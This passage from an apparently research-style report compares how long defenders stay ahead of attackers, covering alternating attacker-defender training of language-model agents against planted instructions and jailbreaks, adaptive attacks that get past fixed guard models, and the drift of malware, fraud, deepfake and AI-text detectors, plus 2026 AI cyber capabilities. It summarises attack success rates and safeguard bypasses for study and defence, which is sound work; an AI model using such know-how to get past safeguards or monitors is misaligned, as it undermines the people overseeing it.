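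The formula assumes the steps are independent. If the overseers share a blind spot, their successes and failures will tend to coincide, and the chance that the whole chain succeeds could be higher or lower than the formula gives, depending on how often each step fails on its own. The chain also requires a model at each intermediate level of ability, so a sudden jump in ability could leave no suitable overseer for the next step.

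A monitor that succeeds once may have to do so again for each new system. Engels and colleagues express this as a half-life, the number of rounds after which the chance of an unbroken record falls to 50%:

half-life in rounds = ln(1/2) / ln(chance of success in each round)

If oversight has a 90% chance of succeeding in each round, the half-life is 6.6 rounds. At 58%, the two-step figure in the table, it is 1.3 rounds. Both calculations hold this chance constant, which would be too optimistic if the overseen systems learned from earlier rounds and the overseer did not.

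## Experiments in which attacker and defender retrain in turn

In nearly all of the language-model experiments described so far, the defender stopped learning before the attacker began. In 2026, several research groups had the two sides take turns learning instead. Attack success often dropped to a few percent within about ten rounds, which looks good for defenders. But such a drop can have more than one cause, and only some of these experiments make it possible to distinguish between them.

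In each round, the attacker writes a batch of attacks on the current defender. The defender responds, and a judge marks each attack as a success or a failure. The judge may be another language model or a program that inspects what the defender did. The researchers update the attacker so that it produces more attacks like the successful ones. They then train the defender to respond correctly to the attacks that worked, mixing in ordinary tasks so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. The next round starts with the updated attacker and defender.

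Suppose attack success falls from 30% to 3% over ten rounds. Both sides may have improved, the defender faster. Or the attacker may have stopped improving, in which case a better attacker could reverse the result. To find out which happened, researchers can repeat the experiment while retraining only one side. If the attacker makes no progress even against a fixed defender, its failure in the full experiment is weak evidence that the defender is strong.

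### Freezing one side

Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, ran this control on AI agents that read material containing planted instructions. The defender was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with seven billion parameters. The attacker was GLM-5.2, a much larger model. They did not retrain the attacker, but it used a record of what had worked in earlier rounds to search for new attacks, and tried 15 per task in each round. The table shows the share of attacks that worked.

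| | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides learn | 29.4% | 3.2% after ten rounds |
| Only the attacker learns | 27.3% | 66.2% at the end |
| Only the defender learns | 40.4% | 4.5% within three rounds, 0% at the end |

The attacker could learn, since its success rate more than doubled when the defender stayed the same. In the last run, the defender faced only the fixed attacks that come with AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. After three rounds it had little left to learn from them. Although attack success in training reached zero, 9.7% of attacks worked on tasks the defender had not seen, compared with 4.2% for the defender from the full loop.

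By the Elo formula, the fall from 29.4% to 3.2% is a shift of about 440 points towards the defender, and the rise from 27.3% to 66.2% is a gain of about 290 points for the attacker. If the attacker improved as much in the full loop as it did against the frozen defender, the defender must have gained about 730 points, compared with only 440 if the attacker didn't improve at all. We can't tell from the frozen run how much the attacker improved in the full loop, because an attack that works on an unchanging defender may be useless against one that keeps learning.

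The control also doesn't test the fully trained defender. The frozen run started at about the same rate as the full loop, so its defender was presumably the untrained one. To test whether the lead lasts, the researchers would have to freeze the defender after the last round and let the attacker continue training.

### Whether the attacker keeps improving

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, did run that test, and also matched frozen versions of the two sides against each other. They trained attacker and defender from the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, again using planted instructions. In half the training matches with an attack, one side faced a saved older version of the other, much as AlphaStar did in its league.

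Cross-play shows that the attacker improved. Against the untrained defender, the untrained attacker succeeded in 38.8% of the runs in which it got a chance to attack. Its success rate rose to 49.6% after it had learned from successful attacks by stronger models, and to 65.7% after it had trained against the defender.

The defender improved too, but less than the paper's headline result suggests. On a test of 1,187 cases against one saved attacker, attacks succeeded 41.3% of the time against an untrained defender and 31.0% against one trained only on fixed attacks. Training against a learning attacker lowered the rate to 28.1%, and adding older opponents lowered it to 25.8%, about five percentage points below the rate for training on fixed attacks.

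Average attack success rose during this training, from 29.3% in the first quarter of the run to 39.9% in the last, so the attacker seems to have been gaining on its training partner while the defender improved on the separate test. In CODEL, attack success fell during training, and the defender also improved on separate tests. The trend in attack success during training is evidently a poor guide to how good the defender has become, though the mix of tasks and opponents in CoER also changed over time.

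An attacker can also keep succeeding while its attacks become less varied. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how varied an attacker's attacks were relative to those it wrote before training. The attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests before each of its updates. After 12 updates, it had kept 89% of its original variety against a defender that was also learning, but only 50% against a frozen one.

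The attacks probably narrowed because the attacker earned a reward only for success. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, so training concentrated on them. Updating the defender delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. Tava ran each version of the experiment only once, so part of the difference between 89% and 50% could be chance.

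A high success rate at the end of a frozen-defender run may therefore mean that the attacker found one weakness and used it repeatedly, not that it became a better attacker in general. CODEL's attacker may have been less prone to this, because its search deliberately returned to options it had seldom tried. A defender that has learned to stop only a narrow range of attacks may do badly against an attacker that starts somewhere else.

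### Attackers from outside the loop

CoER's best-known figure, an attack success rate of 0.2%, comes from a further stage of training. Zhang and colleagues had two stronger models carry out tasks while the saved attackers tried to mislead them. They then trained the defender to imitate 5,760 runs, mostly runs where a stronger model resisted an attack and finished the task. Attack success on the 1,187 cases fell from 25.8% to 0.2%, and the share of tasks the defender completed safely rose from 55% to 76%.

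The alternating loop still helped lower attack success. When the researchers gave an untrained defender demonstrations made under fixed attacks, the attack success rate was 15.0%. Using demonstrations made under the saved attackers lowered it to 6.0%, and also starting from the co-trained defender lowered it to 0.25% in that comparison.

They then froze the finished defender and kept training the attacker. Over 70 more updates, its success rate never rose above 0.6%. This is the most direct evidence in these papers of a lead that lasts, but the attacker may have had almost nothing to learn from. It began this stage with a success rate of 0.36%, and at that rate about 63% of batches of 128 attempts would contain no successes. Disengagement, as Cartlidge and Bullock describe it, would produce the same result. The defender could have a weakness that this attacker would never find, because it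 got no sign of being close.

A different attacker, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, did much better on 949 cases from another benchmark, AgentLAB. It wrote the attacks and could revise each one once after a failure. The table compares attackers from inside and outside each loop.

| Defender | Attackers from the loop | Attackers from outside |
|---|---|---|
| CODEL, final | 3.2% | 8.1% and 12.4% |
| CoER, before the last stage | 25.8% | 15.8% |
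| CoER, final | 0.2% | 14.1% |

The two outside figures for CODEL come from separate test suites, both of which adapt their attacks to the defence. CoER's last stage removed 99% of the successes by the loop's attacker but only 11% of those by GPT-5.4. The second reduction was 16 cases out of 949, which could be due to chance. This suggests that much of what the defender learned in that stage was how to beat the attackers it had trained with.

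The inside and outside tests also use different tasks and attacks, so the gap between the columns is only a rough measure. The last stage did help against some unfamiliar attacks. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of fixed attacks not used in training, the harder set's success rate fell from 17.4% to 2.0%. The defender seems to have become more robust to fixed attacks, but there is little sign that it improved against the one outside attacker that adapted to it.

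Without any special training, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 also let through few of the same attacks from the loop's attacker (0.8% and 0.4%, respectively). These models may be robust, or the attacker may have learned weaknesses specific to the small model it practised on.

### More successes, poorer results

The experiments above counted each attack as either a success or a failure. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, also scored how useful each success was to the attacker. Their attacker, a 14-billion-parameter model, reworded harmful requests to get the chat model Llama-3.1-8B to answer them. A refusal scored 0, and a convincing, specific answer scored close to 1. The team ran three rounds on a single GPU and tested each attacker on 200 requests. The last column below is the average score divided by the share of requests answered.

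| Round | Requests answered | Average score, all requests | Average score per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 76% | 0.22 | 0.29 |

The attacker was winning by a wider margin each round by raw count, but losing on the quality of the answers, which became vaguer and less convincing. Markasserithodi and colleagues conclude that the attacker could no longer get past the defender while keeping to its original aim. The quality score matters more for most kinds of harm, since a vague answer is of little use. But the average score barely changed between the second and third rounds, so the defender's gains against this attacker had nearly stopped.

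The defender also improved against five published attack methods that it had not trained on. The average score of these attacks was 0.48 against the original model and fell to 0.27, 0.16 and 0.12 after successive rounds. In the third round, the loop's own attacker scored higher than the average of the outside methods, so outside attackers are not always the harder test. The most effective outside method, which rewrites its request after a refusal, still scored 0.25.

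Training on a variety of attacks gave the defender broader protection. When the researchers trained a defender on attacks from that one method alone, the method's score fell by 87% on one set of requests and 72% on the other. But the average score across all five methods fell by only 29%, compared with 43% for the defender trained on the first round of the loop.

Some of the improvement made the defender less useful to honest users. After one round it refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it refused more than half of 250 harmless ones chosen because they resemble harmful ones. Its score on a general test of helpfulness fell from 7.4 to 5.5 out of 10. The paper reports these results only for the first round, so part of the later progress could come from refusing still more. This objection applies less to CODEL and CoER, because their defenders completed more tasks under attack after training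 than before.

### Defences that stay fixed after deployment

A company that trains a defender in a loop will usually stop and release it, and attackers can then study a version that no longer changes. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a test with fixed attacks can be in this situation. Meta's filter Llama Guard 3 cut the success rate of plain harmful requests to one model from 26% to 3%. Against an automated attacker that revised its requests after each failure, it cut the success rate only from 98.0% to 97.9%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports more generally that adaptive attackers got past published defences against both harmful requests and planted instructions.

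The same caution applies to *EvoDefense*, in which Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model in a loop and then froze it. On one small chat model, the guard cut the success rates of five kinds of attack from 40–59% to at most 8%. But the attackers had prepared these attacks against the unguarded model, so they had not adapted to the guard.

Le and colleagues propose a defence that keeps learning during use without retraining. When a judge finds an attack has worked, their system writes a rule about what to check for next time. It adds the most relevant rules to the model's instructions in later tasks. This cut the same attacker's success rate from 98.0% to 17.8%, and a second adaptive attacker's from 50.0% to 7.8%.

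They also tested a system that stopped writing new rules after the first 100 requests. Its overall attack success rate was 13.4%, compared with 9.4% for a system that kept writing rules and 23.4% for no defence, so the frozen rules gave about 70% of the reduction. This is encouraging for defences that can't update often, but it comes from a single sequence of requests, and the attacker had a limited number of tries at each. It doesn't show how well the rules would work against someone who spent months looking for gaps in them.

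The rules also made attacks slower. Without a defence, the first attacker succeeded on 98 of 100 requests, typically in its third round of revisions. With the rules, it succeeded on ten, typically after 11 or 12 rounds. Many of those ten successes came early, when the system had few rules, because it can write a rule about an attack only after that attack has succeeded. The rules slightly lowered the model's score on harmless tasks that look suspicious, from 66.9% without rules to 64.7% with a frozen set and 63.1% when it kept adding them.

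### What a longer and fairer experiment would need

These experiments gave the two sides very different resources. In a typical CODEL run, the attacker made about 2,000 calls to GLM-5.2 at a cost of about $20, while the whole run occupied eight GPUs for 14 hours. In KataGo's nine rounds, the attackers used far more compute than the defenders. A fairer design would give both sides equal compute, including what they use for search. It would then repeat the contest with ten times as much for each side, because the compute slopes measured for classifiers suggest that the balance can shift as both sides get more compute.

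Testing the defender against new attackers is even more important. Every few rounds, the researchers could freeze the defender and train several new attackers against it, starting from different models and without access to earlier attacks from the loop. They would record how much compute each attacker needed to succeed, say, 10% of the time. The defender's lead would be growing if that amount kept rising, but if it stayed level, the defender would have learned only to beat the attacker it trained against. Training should also reward the new attackers for varied attacks or near misses, so that they can still learn when few attacks succeed.

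The loops also need to run for much longer. CHASE ran for three rounds, Tava's study for 12 and CODEL for at most 12. CODEL's runs stop early if attack success in training stays below 5% for five rounds. That saves compute, but it ends the run just when the attacker would have to find new attacks. Giving the attacker a larger budget whenever it stalled would better test whether the defender's lead lasts.

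Detecting a slow loss of that lead would take bigger tests than any of these papers used. In one test, CoER's final defender lost three cases out of 1,187, a rate of 0.25%. Researchers would need about 9,400 cases for each version they compared to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. They would also have to repeat the training process several times, since Zhang and colleagues' final defender came from a single training run.

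## Records of deployed detection systems

A training loop lasts hours or days, whereas a spam filter or a bank's fraud detector may face the same opponents for years. Some of these longer contests are well documented, but nobody controlled what either side did, so it is harder to tell why a detector got worse.

### Drift and adaptation

Engineers use the term concept drift for changes in the data that make a trained model out of date. Suppose a shop's fraud detector has learned that an order is risky if the delivery address differs from the cardholder's. In December many honest customers send gifts, so the rule starts to fail and the detector's score falls, although no fraudster has done anything new. The score would also fall if fraudsters noticed which orders the shop blocked and began using matching addresses.

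A shop can handle ordinary drift by retraining its detector on a schedule, but when fraudsters adapt, each retrained version also gives them something new to study.

Running a second detector that never blocks anything could help distinguish drift from adaptation. Drift should lower the scores of both detectors, while adaptation should mainly lower the score of the one in use, because attackers get no feedback from the other. The detectors would have to look for different signs, or an attack changed to get past one would often get past the other too. None of the studies below made this comparison, though one record of a spam filter comes close.

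### Malware tested in order of time

Malware classifiers have some of the longest records, because archives keep dated copies of both malicious and harmless apps. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) showed that earlier tests had made these classifiers look too good. The usual test shuffled apps from all years and trained on some of them, so a classifier could learn from later relatives of the malware it was tested on. They instead trained on Android apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, with malware making up a realistic 10%. One well-known classifier's F1 score fell from 0.91 in the shuffled test to 0.58, and another's fell from 0.83 to 0.32. Much of their apparent advantage had come from training on future data, as in the trading backtests with leakage.

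In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) extended the record to 2025 with about a million Android apps. They trained classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated the classifiers. The table shows the results for the classifier with the highest F1 in the first two periods.

| Apps tested | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 (months held back from training) | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
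| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 51% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64% | 1.3% |

False alarms became rarer while misses soared. A company that judged this classifier by complaints from honest developers would have thought it was improving.

F1 declined too unevenly for a half-life to be useful. It fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, was higher again from 2019 to 2022, and fell once more between 2023 and 2024. Some of that last fall may be due to the small number of malicious apps in the later data, because false alarms lower F1 more when malware is rare. The dataset contains 41,648 malicious apps from 2022 but only 794 from 2024 and 23 from 2025. For example, a classifier that catches 36% of malware and flags 1.3% of harmless apps, tested on 50,000 harmless apps, has an F1 of 0.52 with 50,000 malicious apps, 0.33 with 794 and 0.02 with 23. The share of malware missed is a better measure of the decline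 because it does not depend on how common malware is.

Researchers trained these classifiers years after most of the apps appeared, so the decline can't be a response to them by malware writers. They may have been adapting to commercial antivirus products that look for similar signs. A deployed classifier might have declined faster, because attackers could have probed it.

*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence of ordinary drift. It measured how far malicious and harmless apps had each moved from their 2013 patterns. The harmless apps had moved further, especially in how their code was structured, probably because Android and programmers' habits had changed. This conflicts with Haque and colleagues' suggestion that false alarms stayed low because harmless apps behave consistently. Both sets of measurements make sense if the classifiers learned what the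 malware of 2013 looked like and let through anything unfamiliar. They would then pass new harmless apps and also new malware, whether or not its author was trying to hide it.

### What retraining restores, and what it costs

Kamol and colleagues also tested two methods of updating a classifier with 400 newly labelled apps a month. With the better method, F1 was 0.96 on apps from 2014, 0.87 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 0.71 on those from 2018 onwards. The best classifier using the same kind of data without updates scored 0.36 on the last group. Updates therefore preserved much of the classifier's lead, but the choice of method mattered just as much, since the other method scored only 0.21 with the same number of labels.

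To label a file, an expert may have to take it apart to find out what it does. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) asked how few labels would be enough to update a malware classifier. They set each classifier to flag 1% of harmless files and measured how much malware it caught. The table shows the best result in each row for one type of classifier.

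| Labels used for updates | Windows malware caught | Android malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 57% | 72% |
| The classifier's own guesses, for 80% of new files | 48% | 71% |
| Experts label 1% of new files | 69% | 75% |
| Experts label 10% | 86% | 81% |
| Experts label all of them | 87% | 83% |

Updating the classifier with a well-chosen tenth of the labels worked almost as well as using all of them. The best selection methods mostly picked files that the classifier was unsure about. Using the classifier's own guesses as labels was worse than not updating at all, because the classifier was then trained on its own mistakes.

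Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 files a day. Without updates, the better-performing of the two classifiers described above had an average F1 of 0.58 over two years. Labelling 709 apps, which would take about nine days at that rate, raised it to 0.71, and labelling 3,589 apps (about 45 days) raised it to 0.78. Labelling all 71,988 apps raised it only to 0.82 and would have taken about 900 days, longer than the two-year test.

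A company can also set aside the apps its classifier is unsure about. This raised F1 to 0.72 without retraining, but it left 10,283 apps for people to inspect. At the same rate, that is about 129 days' work, so quarantine took more work than labelling 3,589 apps and achieved less.

Reliable labels also take time, because antivirus products keep changing their verdicts on a new app for about a year. Haque and colleagues found that 5% of the 2017 apps labeled as malware in their dataset now have no detections. A company that retrains its classifier every month therefore has to accept some wrong labels, but waiting for reliable ones leaves the classifier out of date for longer.

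Training a classifier on only the newest apps takes fewer resources, but it gets worse at classifying older ones. Haque and colleagues updated one classifier each year using only that year's apps and retrained another on all the apps collected up to then. After the 2022 update, the first had an average F1 score of 0.76 across all years of the dataset, and the second had 0.85.

### Spam filters

Of these records, Mason (2005) comes closest to separating drift from adaptation. It tracked how much spam a single rule in SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, caught before and after the rule's release in September 2004. For the four months before that, the rule was in the project's code but not in a released version. Few spammers would have met it during those months, so the release date works much like the publication date of a trading pattern.

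The rule's effectiveness stayed about the same until its release and then declined slightly. It was still catching a good portion of spam in May 2005. The timing suggests that spammers adapted somewhat, but not much. Mason suspected that many of them used pirated mailing software and could not get updates for it. Opponents who are able to adapt may still be slow to do so.

*The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin* reports that SpamAssassin's overall effectiveness changed little over two years, while both the spam and the filter changed. This looks like the Red Queen pattern, though the source is an undergraduate project. Measuring how much the updates contributed would require running old versions of the filter on newer spam. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues similarly proposed including filters in the study of spam, since most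 researchers had looked only at archives of messages.

### Payment fraud

Banks learn about much of the fraud they miss because customers complain, so payment fraud has a fuller and more current record. The trade body UK Finance collects figures from UK banks and card companies. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts each defrauded card or account as one case, so a person who loses money from two cards counts as two cases.

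The figures separate unauthorised fraud, such as the use of stolen card details, from authorised fraud, in which a criminal tricks the victim into sending money. The 2024 figures below come from MoneyAge's *Over £1.1bn stolen through fraud in 2024* and Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*, and the rest come from FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*.

| Losses | 2024, as first published | 2025 | Reported change |
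|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | £722 million | £703 million | −5% |
| Authorised | over £450 million | £576 million | +19% |
| Total | £1.17 billion | £1.28 billion | +4% |

The reported changes do not match the two columns, where the total rises 9%, from £1.17 billion to £1.28 billion. UK Finance seems to have either revised its 2024 total up by about 5% or widened what it covers. A trend built from the original reports would overstate the rise in fraud.

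Banks were most successful against unauthorised fraud. According to Neopay's *UK Finance Fraud Report 2026* (2026), they prevented £1.68 billion of it in 2025, about 70% of the known attempts by value. But criminals changed which kinds they attempted. FF News reports that in the first half of 2025, losses from cheque fraud fell by 41% and losses from remote banking fraud by 24%, while cases involving stolen card details rose by 22%. Banks said that criminals were tricking victims into handing over the one-time passcodes that banks use to confirm that a customer is genuine. Remote purchase fraud, which also relies on stolen card details, had been falling for several years before cases rose by 22% in 2024.

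Authorised fraud cases fell by 20% in 2024, which UK Finance attributed to better detection technology and greater customer awareness, but losses rose by 19% in 2025. This suggests that a defender's success can be brief, though it is not clean evidence that fraudsters beat the detectors, because cases and losses can move differently and new rules on reimbursing victims were also in force. Payment Expert's *UK Finance* (2026) describes a wider shift from technical attacks towards targeting people directly, which is consistent with the rise in losses. A bank's detector has fewer signs of fraud to detect when the real customer makes the payment from their usual phone. Fraudsters can therefore adapt to a good detector by choosing a kind of fraud it was not built for, without learning to get past it.

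In a statement on the 2025 figures, UK Finance (2026) refers to "the technological advantage fraudsters currently enjoy". The banks it represents want technology and telecoms companies to bear more of the cost of fraud, so they have a reason to stress that advantage. The loss figures also leave out the honest payments that banks delay or block by mistake as they try to keep ahead of fraudsters.

### Deepfakes

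Deepfakes are images, audio and video made or altered with AI. Detectors have done well on academic test sets but much worse on deepfakes in circulation. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 2024, collected from social media and from users of a detection platform. It measured their performance by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

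The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower than on earlier test sets for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images. Since an AUC cannot exceed 1, the detectors averaged at most 0.50, 0.52 and 0.55, little or no better than guessing. Commercial detectors and open-source ones retrained on the new material did better, but neither matched human forensic analysts. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on this test. It also cites a separate benchmark in which simple changes to image quality defeated most open-source detectors.

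These results compare two kinds of material and do not follow one detector over time. The open-source detectors may never have had a lead outside the laboratory to lose. People who use a detection platform probably send it items they already find hard to judge, so the test may also be harder than everyday use. The drop could also have happened without anyone adapting to the detectors, because developers improve image generators mainly to make the pictures look better, and this can defeat a detector by accident.

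Retraining recovered part of the gap, but the benchmark's summary results do not show how long the improvement lasts. Labeling is also a problem, because if forensic analysts are more accurate than any detector, a company needs their time to label the examples its detector gets wrong.

### AI-written text

The best detectors of AI-written text have done far better, at least on unaltered text. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one. According to Chicago Booth, their business school, they collected about 2,000 human-written passages, from restaurant reviews to novels, and had four language models write similar ones.

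The technology news site The Decoder reported on a study in which the commercial detector Pangram missed at most 2% of the passages from any model and almost never flagged human writing. The open-source detector in the study flagged between 30% and 69% of human texts as AI-written. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief on the same study, puts the upper figure at 78%. The study tested detectors at more than one threshold, which may explain the difference.

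The threshold is the score above which a detector calls a text AI-written. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more AI text but wrongly flags more honest writers. Jabarian and Imas suggest that a school or employer should first decide how many false accusations it can accept, then compare how much AI text each detector misses within that limit. With a limit of 0.5%, a university that checks 10,000 honest essays could wrongly flag up to 50 of them. Pangram was the only detector to meet this limit without losing accuracy.

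Epoch AI, a research organisation, later tested Pangram and two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai. Of 495 human passages written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. The Decoder reports that no detector missed more than 0.7% of the texts that a language model had written from a simple prompt. But detection rates dropped sharply when the models imitated a particular author's style. In Jabarian and Imas's study, GPTZero and Originality.ai also did worse on text that a "humanizer" tool had altered to avoid detection. Neither test let a writer revise a text until it passed, so both may understate how well a persistent writer could evade detection.

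None of these tests tracked a detector that was left without updates as new language models came out. The low error rates therefore show that companies that can update their detectors have stayed ahead on unaltered text, but not how quickly they would fall behind if they stopped updating. Updating a text detector should be easier than updating a malware detector in one respect, because a company can generate as much AI text as it wants and knows the correct label. Text known to be human is harder to obtain. Passages from before 2022 are reliably human, but they can't show whether false alarms will increase as people's writing changes.

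Very low false alarm rates are also hard to verify. Pangram claims a rate of 1 in 10,000, while Wheeler (2026) found 1 in 800 in his own sample. If that was a single error in 800 texts, it doesn't refute the claim, because 8% of samples that size would contain at least one error even at the claimed rate. Epoch AI found that Pangram made no errors in 495 passages, but that rules out only rates above about 0.6%. Supporting a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 human texts without an error.

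### Attacks that nobody counts

Wheeler points out that false alarms are much easier to measure than misses, since a text from before language models must be human-written, while nobody knows how many recent texts are AI-written. Every record of detection has this problem to some degree. Missed fraud is easier to count than missed AI essays, because a defrauded customer usually notices the missing money, while a teacher who receives an undetected AI essay has no reason to complain.

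If attacks become harder to notice, a detector can get much worse while its recorded detection rate barely changes. Suppose it stops 90 of 100 attacks, and the operator later discovers five of the ten it missed. The operator then knows of 95 attacks and records a detection rate of 90 out of 95, or 95%. A year later the detector stops only 80 of 100, but the missed attacks are better hidden, and the operator discovers only five of the 20. The recorded rate is now 80 out of 85, or 94%, although the detector misses twice as many attacks as before.

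Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) identified some of these misses in *EMBER2024*. They collected 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, initially flagged. When VirusTotal scanned the files again at least 30 days later, five or more products flagged each one. The dataset labels a file harmless if every product still misses it, so a new detector that correctly flagged such a file would appear to have raised a false alarm.

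Operators also choose what to publish. Pangram itself reported its rate of 1 in 10,000, and the 90-day record of the *SHERLOCK* fraud system comes from a single deployment. Companies have little reason to describe a detector that failed, and a detailed account could help attackers. Published records therefore probably overstate defenders' success by an unknown amount.

An operator can estimate how many attacks its detector misses by having experts inspect a random sample of what it let through. This is slow when attacks are rare. If one in 1,000 files that pass is malicious, finding ten of them takes about 10,000 inspections, or 125 days' work at 80 files a day. Even then, the true rate could be half the estimate or nearly double it.

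## Cybersecurity in 2026: how long a head start lasts

In April 2026 the US company Anthropic had an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find unknown flaws in software and build working attacks on them without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders. The company expected attackers to get a similar model before long and hoped defenders would fix enough software first. Whether this works depends on how soon attackers get such a model and how quickly defenders can fix the flaws they find.

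### Who had the model first

Anthropic announced the programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to 12 months, and said it hoped to give defenders a permanent advantage.

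The partners soon found far more flaws than before. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model.

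Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The model reported 6,202 vulnerabilities it rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious. But Anthropic had so far told maintainers about only 530 serious bugs, and they had patched 75.

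In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) questioned the low number of fixes. He wrote that something about the data seemed "fishy" and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic says the number is low because many of the reports were recent, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

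Anthropic also says that a serious bug takes two weeks on average to patch, which is hard to reconcile with only 75 of the 530 reported bugs being fixed. If the company had reported the bugs evenly over six weeks, and maintainers had fixed them at a steady rate that averaged two weeks per bug, about two-thirds would have been patched by the time of the update. The actual share, 14%, would fit an average of about 19 weeks. The two-week figure may cover only bugs that maintainers had already fixed, which would leave out the slow ones. The true average could also be well below 19 weeks if most of the reports were very recent or many fixes went uncounted.

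Companies can fix their own code faster. Business customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that Anthropic sells openly. Those flaws may have been less serious, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. But they are consistent with the earlier point that finding flaws faster does not help a defender who can't patch them any faster.

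### When others caught up

Anthropic was ahead of its closest US rival by very little, if at all. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten, a difference that could easily be chance. Mythos Preview also completed a second range that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

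Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that, by late June, a specialised version of OpenAI's model outperformed Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. It also reports that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models. Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right, the programme helped defenders with their work more than it gave them a lead.

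These rivals were still closed models, whose developers can refuse requests and ban users. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, bring a bigger change. Their safeguards are easy to remove, and the developer can't recall the models after release. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, launched an open-weight model called GLM-5.3, but held the weights back for about two weeks of safety testing with selected partners.

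Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write for Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". If so, the head start over people who can download a model would have lasted just under five months. They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, and had predicted this outcome, so other tests are a useful check.

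The sources don't all agree. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that Epoch AI builds from cyber benchmarks. On that index, GLM-5.3 scores where the best closed models stood six to seven months before August, in January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but still behind the leading models.

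Part of the disagreement may come from tests measuring different skills. In Z.ai's own results, reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a benchmark for finding and confirming flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%. On another benchmark, for building attacks on hardened software, it scored 54.4%, up from its predecessor's 24.4% but far below Mythos 5's 78.0%. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, while attackers also have to exploit them, so for a while GLM-5.3 may have been closer to the best available tool for defence than to the best one for attack.

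The evidence was clearer for the next open model. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with Mythos 5 on three new ranges that had stronger security than the earlier ones. The two performed about equally, and neither completed the hardest range. Moonshot had published the weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out and seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The head start over attackers who rely on open models therefore lasted between five and seven months. It may have been much shorter over attackers who could misuse a rival's closed model.

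### How large a lead of five months is

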